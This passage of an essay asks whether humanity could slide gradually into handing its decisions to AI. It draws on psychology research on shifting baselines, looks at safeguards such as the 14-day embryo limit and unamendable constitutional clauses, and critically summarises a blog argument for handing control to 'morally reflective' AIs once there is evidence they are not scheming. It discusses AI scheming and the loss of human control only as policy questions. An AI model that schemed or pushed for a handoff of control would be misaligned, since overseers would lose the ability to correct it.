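Another team found the opposite. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people cheated at double the rate when opportunities started small and grew. The researchers' paper, *The Slippery Slope* (2015), attributes this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. Such people have noticed what they are doing and could give reasons for it, but they wouldn't find those reasons convincing if they had nothing to gain. A firm that explains why its latest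 handover to machines doesn't count might be doing the same thing.

We can't conclude from these studies that people generally accept gradually what they would refuse at once. It seems to depend on what they are doing and what they get out of it.

### When clear cases become rare

People's standards can move even when they are paying attention and trying to be consistent. In the first experiment of *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 coloured dots one at a time and decided whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some of the students, who then started to call dots blue that they had earlier classed as purple. In further experiments, the shift occurred even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for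 being consistent.

The effect also appeared in judgments that matter more. As threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. Other participants played members of an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as clearly unethical ones became rare.

These results are not evidence for the frog story. In one experiment, Levari and colleagues made blue dots rare suddenly for some participants and gradually for others, and the judgments of both groups shifted. People's standards moved because clear cases had become rare, whether suddenly or gradually.

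In another experiment, blue dots became more common, and participants called fewer of the borderline ones blue. This is closer to a succession, in which machine decisions would become more common. People might then count fewer borderline cases as a machine taking over. As decisions made entirely by people became rare, people might also widen their idea of a "human decision" to include a minister signing a machine's draft without reading it. Both shifts would make the transition look smaller than it was, but predicting them from judgments about coloured dots is a large extrapolation.

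The effect may also be less universal than it first seemed. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies in which it appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that cultural learning plays a part. It also shrinks or disappears if the few remaining blue dots are bluer than before. Perhaps an occasional, very clear example of the old way would likewise keep people's standards from shifting.

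Albrecht and Spektor also trained a simple neural network on categories whose frequency changed, and it made the opposite mistake. It recognised every item in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. People can make this mistake too, for instance when they search luggage for weapons that rarely turn up. So if a society used machines to watch for a slow loss, their judgments might also drift, though not necessarily in the same direction as people's.

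A standard can change without getting worse. Levari and colleagues note that the concept of aggression has widened since 1960 from unprovoked attacks to acts such as asking people where they are from. Some see this as political correctness and others as social awakening, and the researchers take no side. A society that has nearly stopped flogging children may be right to start worrying about shouting at them. But if it worries only because flogging has become rare, its new standard is no better supported than the old one. The change needs another justification, such as evidence that shouting does lasting harm.

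### What counts as normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured decline from there. The stocks could therefore dwindle over a century without anyone measuring the whole loss.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for the same thing among fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California in 2005. They interviewed 108 people from three generations. The oldest fishers named five times as many once-abundant, now depleted species as the youngest. The young fishers had never known the earlier abundance, so they hadn't had to get used to losing it. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to the timescale of a succession, although it compares generations who were alive at the same time.

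A baseline can also move within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, analysed more than two billion social media posts from the United States. People posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for their area, but soon stopped if the same temperatures kept returning. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against roughly the last two to eight years.

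A baseline like this could hide most of a slow change. If something changes at a steady rate *r* and people compare the present with *L* years ago, they perceive a change of *r* × *L*, however long the process has been going on. If the baseline is five years, people in the 80-step transition lasting 2,000 years, described earlier, would perceive a fifth of a step at any time, even after 79 steps. In the 80-step transition lasting 20 years, they would perceive 20 steps. Nobody knows whether people remember their institutions and values for as short a time as they remember the weather, and written records could lengthen the baseline. But if the two kinds of memory are at all similar, slowness makes a change much harder to see.

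Moore and colleagues also measured mood from the wording of the posts. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. Similarly, people who stop complaining about a strange future may have formed an adaptive preference, or they may be as unhappy as before and no longer see anything unusual to complain about.

How information is presented also affects what people notice. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw a chart of a town's winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The trends in both charts were equally strong, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. According to Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog*, they even thought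 the temperature had changed more.

A follow-up with 398 people suggested why. A series of yes-or-no answers makes people think things changed suddenly, even if the underlying change was steady. Another experiment, with 247 people, found the same difference in perceived severity using real records of lakes and temperatures. The researchers see the yes-or-no format as a way to communicate a slow danger without misstating the data. But the sudden change is an illusion, so the experiment can't show whether the temperature chart made people worry too little or the lake chart made them worry too much.

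Real shocks don't necessarily change minds much. In a survey with 1,605 responses, reported in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, each record-breaking day was associated with a rise of less than a hundredth of a point, on a five-point scale, in how people rated the daytime heat compared with earlier years. Record-breaking days had no clear effect on whether people believed in climate change.

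### The changes people expect in themselves

Gandhi could stop after four pills because he correctly predicted what his later selves would do. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives some reason to think that most people couldn't make such a prediction. In a sample of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. Thirty-year-olds, for example, predicted that they would change less by forty than forty-year-olds said they had changed since thirty. The pattern held at every age, though older people reported less change.

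The mistake can cost people money. On average, participants would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

These studies rely on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case their predictions could still be right. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the answers with a separate study that had tested a group of Americans twice, about ten years apart, and the remembered changes looked about the right size. They had no such check for values. The studies also measured how much people expected to change, not which changes they would approve of.

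If the finding holds for values, people who agree to an early step will tend to overestimate how firmly they will refuse a later one, like the short-sighted Gandhi, who always plans to stop soon. This would weaken their consent to the early step.

### Survival, uploading and extinction

Research on how people judge personal identity bears more directly on succession. In 2015, the philosopher Kevin Tobia had people read about a man whose character changes drastically after an accident, as Phineas Gage's is said to have done when an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. In one version a kind man became cruel, and in the other a cruel man became kind. The change was equally large in both, but people were more inclined to say that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found in 2014 that people treat moral traits as more important to a person's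 identity than most other mental traits, including many memories.

If people think about humanity in the same way, they will be more willing to say it has survived a transition when they like the result. Their answer would then partly reflect whether they thought the change was good, so a defender of succession couldn't use it as independent evidence that nothing had been lost.

In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied 952 people's attitudes to mind uploading. People who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve of it, and those more prone to disgust about sex were more likely to condemn it. Science fiction may make uploading seem normal, which would support the idea that exposure softens resistance, or people who already like uploading may read more science fiction.

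Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked more than 2,500 British and American participants about human extinction. One question compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Only about 23% of the British participants thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, about 47% did. People seem to pay more attention to the end of humanity itself when nobody is killed.

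This is some evidence against the view that people will overlook a gentle succession. But the participants read a plain description of the final outcome, which people in the middle of a gradual transition might never get. General surveys on whether AI should replace humanity have the same limitation, because they measure what people now think of the end state, not what they would agree to on the way there.

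### How to test it

None of the experiments described here had people accept or refuse succession one step at a time. A study could do this using a detailed description of a final world, such as one where machines make every important decision and a small human population lives in comfort. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read about the final world and say whether they accept it in place of ours. The second would read about ten steps leading to that world and compare each step only with the one before. The third would read about the same steps with a description of the present world beside each. Afterwards, everyone would compare the final world with the present one.

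If people who took the steps were more willing to accept the final world than people who saw it at once, gradualness would have made a difference. If that gap disappeared when the people taking the steps kept the present world in view, those without that view had probably lost track of where they began. Another group could start in the machine world and take the same steps in reverse. If they agreed just as readily, people would be accepting steps regardless of direction.

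Researchers would find it harder to separate a moved standard from real reconsideration, since in both cases people could look at the entire path and still approve. They could ask these people for their reasons and present those reasons to others who hadn't taken the steps. Someone who has learned something can usually explain it to others, so an argument that convinces only people who have got used to the change is more likely to reflect a moved standard. This method could miss some real learning, since Callard's student might be unable to explain Bach to a friend who had never listened to him.

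The study would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 50%. With 38 in each, as in the first penny experiment, it could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more.

It would also last an hour or so, while a succession could take centuries, and the people at its end would not have been there at the start. Psychologists have imitated this turnover in a laboratory. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell put small groups in a dark room with a point of light that didn't move but seemed to. The groups at first included assistants who greatly exaggerated the movement, and the other members followed them. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the members one at a time, so that each newcomer learned from the others. The exaggeration survived for four or five "generations" after the last assistant had left,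 but it faded as newcomers trusted their own eyes a little more than their predecessors had.

Researchers could use the same procedure to pass a series of decisions about succession down a chain of participants. In the original experiment, the newcomers' eyesight pulled their answers back towards what they would have said alone. Everyone in the new chain would likewise be an unaltered human, whereas in a real succession the newcomers' own nature might also have changed.

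## What rules could stop a gradual transition in time?

People who expect their descendants to lose track of the starting point can leave them rules. Gandhi's oath to take only five pills was such a rule, known as a Schelling fence, but only he had to keep it. A society would have to write its fence into law and rely on people who had never agreed to it to uphold it. Several countries have set a legal limit for research on human embryos, and scientists have recently reached it.

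### The fourteenth day

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow scientists to do with embryos outside the body. The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) describes development as continuous, with no single biological stage at which research ought to stop. The committee faced a version of the heap paradox, but it set a precise limit on research anyway to calm public anxiety.

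Some witnesses thought only pain mattered, so research could continue until the nervous system began to form, at 22 or 23 days, or until it began to work, which was probably much later, with a few days subtracted for safety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed a limit of 17 days, and the British Medical Association proposed 14. The committee chose 14 because the primitive streak, a line of cells along the future axis of the body, appears at about day 15. It took this to be the start of the embryo's development as an individual, and it recommended making research beyond the limit a crime.

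Warnock wanted the limit on embryo research set in days rather than by stage of development because people could apply it consistently, according to *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* by PET, a British charity that works on fertility and genetics. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

Parliament adopted the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1990, and many other countries followed. *The 14-day rule* (Lovell-Badge, 2022) covers 22 countries that do a lot of research. Twelve had a 14-day limit, Switzerland had a seven-day limit, five prohibited embryo research, and four, including the United States, had no specific limit in national law.

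For decades the 14-day rule prevented no experiments because, as Scientific American reports, scientists couldn't keep embryos alive that long before 2016. Then two teams reached 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities, according to The Hastings Center. It set no new limit. PET's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines* explains that such research would need special oversight, and that the society also called for public discussion.

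In 2024 the UK's fertility regulator recommended extending the limit on human embryo research from 14 days to 28 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*), but only Parliament can change it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, still gave 14 days as the UK limit in its *Public dialogue* in December 2026. It had planned to publish a full review that autumn, setting out options without recommending one.

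Other countries have relaxed related rules without changing the 14-day limit. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, but grow them for only 14 days. Some members of Warnock's committee had warned in 1984 that deliberately creating embryos would be a slippery slope. Britain allowed it, and its 14-day limit has not changed.

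### Erosion or learning?

If Parliament does move the limit to 28 days, people will disagree about whether it has learned something or given in. They can compare the new reasons with the old ones. Nobody has discovered that the primitive streak forms later than Warnock's committee thought, so if individual development begins there, this reason for stopping is as strong as it was in 1984. The difference is that obeying the rule now means giving up more, because scientists could use older embryos to study miscarriage and congenital disorders. The proposed limit is also later than every limit for which the 1984 report gave a date, including the 22 or 23 days suggested by some of those who cared only about pain.

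That looks like erosion, but the committee wanted the 14-day limit to reassure the public and never claimed to have discovered the number. Public opinion may have changed for good reasons. PET's *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research* describes a public dialogue in which many participants supported some extension after considering what it might do for IVF and for women who have repeated miscarriages, which are reasons they could explain to an opponent.

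If the limit on embryo research moves from 14 days to 28, it will probably move again unless the new limit has a reason of its own, because the argument that scientists could learn more will be just as good on day 28. BioEdge (2025) reports that the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and his colleagues want to pass day 14 in small, measured steps. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but a fixed limit is supposed to stop people from approving one small step after another.

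The procedure for changing a limit also matters. A commentary from the Royal Society of Canada objects that the stem cell society dropped the limit before the public discussed it, and that people could just as well have discussed shortening it. If reviews can only loosen a limit, it will drift upward even if most reviews change nothing. Suppose a limit starts at 14 days and each review has a one-in-five chance of adding another 14. After ten reviews, the expected limit is 42 days. On this test, a decision by Parliament after open debate would have a better claim to count as learning than the society's decision did.

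Scientists can now also get round the limit by growing models of embryos from stem cells. The Nuffield Council says that these models fall outside the UK's existing rules, though they may come to resemble real embryos closely. The Council wants separate prohibitions for the models, such as a ban on implanting them, because treating them as embryos has effectively halted the research in Australia. Courts could similarly get round a law reserving certain decisions for human judges if they could call a machine an "adviser" and approve everything it wrote.

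### Keeping the start in view

Most of what people might lose in a succession can't be counted in days, so rules could instead require regular comparisons between the present and the starting point. This would address both the recruiter's habit of ignoring small differences and the shifting baselines that hid the decline of the fish.

Suppose again that each generation keeps 99% of the original traits it inherits. A rule against changing more than 2% in one generation would never be broken. A rule that required a halt once a fifth of the original traits were gone would take effect in the 23rd generation. But a later parliament might think it absurd to compare the living with people dead for centuries, and update the baseline every ten generations. Each review would then find a loss of less than 10%, so the rule would never require a halt.

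Reviewers also need to know what the first generation valued and why. The Warnock report is a good model because it records the limits the committee rejected and the objections of members who disagreed. If it had given only the 14-day limit on embryo research, we could hardly tell whether a 28-day limit was consistent with the committee's reasons.

Records are easy to neglect. Somebody has to copy them, explain the old words and decide which parts matter, and will do so with the values of their own time. Having several groups that distrust one another each keep a copy would help. But even a perfect record has no authority by itself. Historians still read fifteenth-century manuals for hunting witches, but nobody follows them. Our descendants could likewise read about our attachment to human life without sharing it.

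### Steps that people can take back

A rule that every step must be reversible addresses the risk that people accept a gradual transition because they expect to be able to stop partway, then find that they can't. For steps to stay reversible, people have to practise reversing them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars once satellites made it seem unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with the satellites. A government that let machines run its tax office could likewise have people run it for a month every few years.

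The exercise costs money, which a rival could save by skipping it. Officials would be tempted to shorten it from a month to a week, and then to let the machines help.

Some steps also become irreversible for moral reasons. If the machines in the tax office were conscious and wanted to go on living, switching them off might be killing them. So people who wanted to keep their options open would have to be careful about creating such machines at all, even ones that worked well and were easy to unplug.

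### Harder votes

Irreversible steps could require more than a simple majority, which would make it harder to impose them on people who never agreed. But even a two-thirds rule would not have stopped the three voters who went from A to D, because they approved each step by two to one.

We can work out what would. Suppose everyone ends up preferring the start to the finish, and their preferences are consistent and never change. Each voter must then have failed to prefer at least one of the steps, since otherwise they would prefer the finish. If there were *k* steps, at least one of them must have lacked the support of 1/*k* of the voters or more. To rule out such a path, every step would need support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of them:

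| Steps in the path | Support needed for each step |
|---|---|
| 3 | more than 67% |
| 10 | more than 90% |
| 80 | more than 98.75% |

Even then, the rule guarantees only that at least one voter prefers the final state to the first. The more steps someone divides a change into, the less a higher majority requirement protects people from it. It would work better to vote occasionally on whether to accept all the changes since the start, and to require a large majority to continue.

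People can get around a supermajority requirement for irreversible steps by classifying a step as reversible, so that an ordinary majority is enough, or by changing the voting rule first. For years the US Senate needed 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a nominee. In 2013, 52 senators voted to reinterpret the rule so that a simple majority was enough for most nominees, and in 2017 another majority extended this to Supreme Court nominees.

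### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions have provisions that no majority can change. Germany's, adopted in 1949, forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and federalism. Its drafters remembered how the previous constitution's own amendment procedure had helped to destroy it in March 1933, when two-thirds of the parliament, under heavy intimidation, voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own.

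India's constitution has no clause that protects parts of it from amendment, but its Supreme Court set a limit in 1973, in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*. The judges ruled, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not alter its *basic structure*. They reasoned that the power to amend a constitution doesn't include the power to replace it. The court has never given a complete list of what is basic, but it has included free elections, secularism and review by the courts. In 1980 it struck down an amendment in which Parliament had declared its own amending power unlimited.

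India's basic structure doctrine is the closest that existing law comes to rejecting the fifth premise of the argument for gradual succession, because under it a series of amendments can exceed Parliament's power even if each one follows the correct procedure. The doctrine still allows the constitution to change, and Parliament has amended it more than a hundred times. But judges usually hear a challenge to one amendment at a time. To catch a slow replacement, they would have to consider the combined effect of the latest amendment and all the earlier ones.

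They would also have to remain independent. Within days of the 1973 ruling, the Indian government passed over three judges who had voted with the majority and made one of the dissenters Chief Justice. Two years later he assembled a bench to reconsider the ruling, then dissolved it after two days of argument. The doctrine survived. Honduras had a similar protection in its 1982 constitution, which barred presidents from serving again and prohibited anyone from amending that article. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the sitting president won a second term.

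### The mistakes that rules preserve

All these rules give earlier people power over later ones, and earlier people have often been wrong. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. President Lincoln was willing to accept it, and a few states ratified it, but the Civil War halted the process. If the amendment had been adopted and obeyed, Congress could not have proposed the one that ended slavery in 1865.

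In 1789, Thomas Jefferson stated a general form of the main objection to binding our descendants. He told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison answered that the living inherit improvements the dead had made, and owe something in return. He also worried that nobody could rely on a government that kept lapsing.

An expiry date is useful for rules about succession because it makes each generation reconsider the reasons for them. But if a limit lapses unless people renew it, those who want it gone only have to prevent a vote. It would be safer to require a review while leaving the limit in force until people decide otherwise.

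Rules also differ in whether they leave later people able to correct them. The slavery amendment was designed to prevent correction. A rule that protected elections, or forbade anyone to engineer children who couldn't question how they were raised, would restrict one generation so that the next could still change its mind. This distinction doesn't remove the objection, because people may sincerely disagree about which abilities they need to correct mistakes. But it suggests protecting very few things permanently and using ordinary laws for the rest.

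### Between drift and lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that is good at choosing its future, rather than for a particular future. He calls this *viatopia* in an essay of that name, which Forethought published in January 2026. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes viatopia as a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. The practical work MacAskill lists in *Better Futures* includes AI rights, the governance of space and better collective decisions.

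For succession, this would mean going ahead with changes that left people wiser or more secure and postponing those that closed off alternatives. This approach avoids the error of the slavery amendment because nobody has to know the right values in advance. But keeping options open is also a value that can drift. A society might decide after a century that it had reflected enough, or never agree that it had. MacAskill's proposal therefore still needs rules about who may end the temporary state, and it doesn't protect against a competitor who refuses to wait.

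The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter, that we should hand most important decisions to AIs. If values stay roughly the same for millions of years, somebody must have locked them in, which would be as bad as the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on us. If values drift, our descendants will end up alien even without AI, as Hanson argues. The blogger concludes that giving power to AIs that change their values through careful moral reasoning would be better than leaving the outcome to competition.

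Bentham's Bulldog would not hand control to AIs without strong evidence that they weren't scheming. The AIs would also need good judgement in lower-stakes work such as running a company, skill at philosophy, stable preferences, vastly greater cognitive ability than humans, and a willingness to keep revising their values. An early handoff should be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. Governments could require AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan before acting on it, and humans might keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

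The dilemma leaves out people who change their values slowly for reasons they accept. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans will do much of this, since people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. That worry is reasonable, but it would be hard to tell whether AIs were doing any better. Bentham's Bulldog argues that giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve them. But an amateur can see that Carlsen wins, and ethics has no comparable way to check who is right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers to compare the AIs with the best humans, and leaves the details to a later essay. If the AIs reached conclusions that horrified the philosophers, nobody would know whether the AIs had passed the test.

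The safeguards have problems. AIs from rival companies might agree because they learned from much the same text, in which case their agreement would count for little more than one opinion. The right to take back control also conflicts with the proposal's plan to give digital minds political rights. Digital minds might soon greatly outnumber humans, who would then need their votes to reverse anything. Bentham's Bulldog rightly notes, against the critics, that leaving humans in charge can be irreversible too, because humans have locked in harmful institutions before.

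### Who would enforce the rules?

The 14-day limit is fairly easy to enforce because embryo research in the UK needs a licence and inspectors can check an embryo's age. Even so, the Canadian commentary warns that countries without rules could become havens for longer experiments. A limit on succession would be much harder to enforce, since firms, parents and governments would all be taking steps towards it, often in private. Inspectors would probably use machines to monitor other machines. The inspectors' values would also be changing, unlike those of the friend who held Gandhi's possessions.

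One country could enforce its rules at home and still lose out to others, so many people conclude that the rules must be global. Suppose twenty countries must all keep a limit, and each has an independent 2% chance of abandoning it in any year. The chance that all twenty still keep it after ten years is under 2%. A single world authority would remove that problem, but it could fall under the control of people who would abuse it. If the chance of that were also 2% a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century would be only about 13%. These figures are invented, but states do abandon agreements and rulers do abuse power.

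An authority strong enough to prevent succession everywhere could also decide what everyone's descendants may become. Hanson fears that such control would keep humanity at home to decay, and a tyrant could use it to make the present order permanent. The danger would be smaller if the authority could only delay a short list of irreversible steps and could not order any steps itself. National courts and rival states would need enough power to resist the authority, but some of them could then ignore it.
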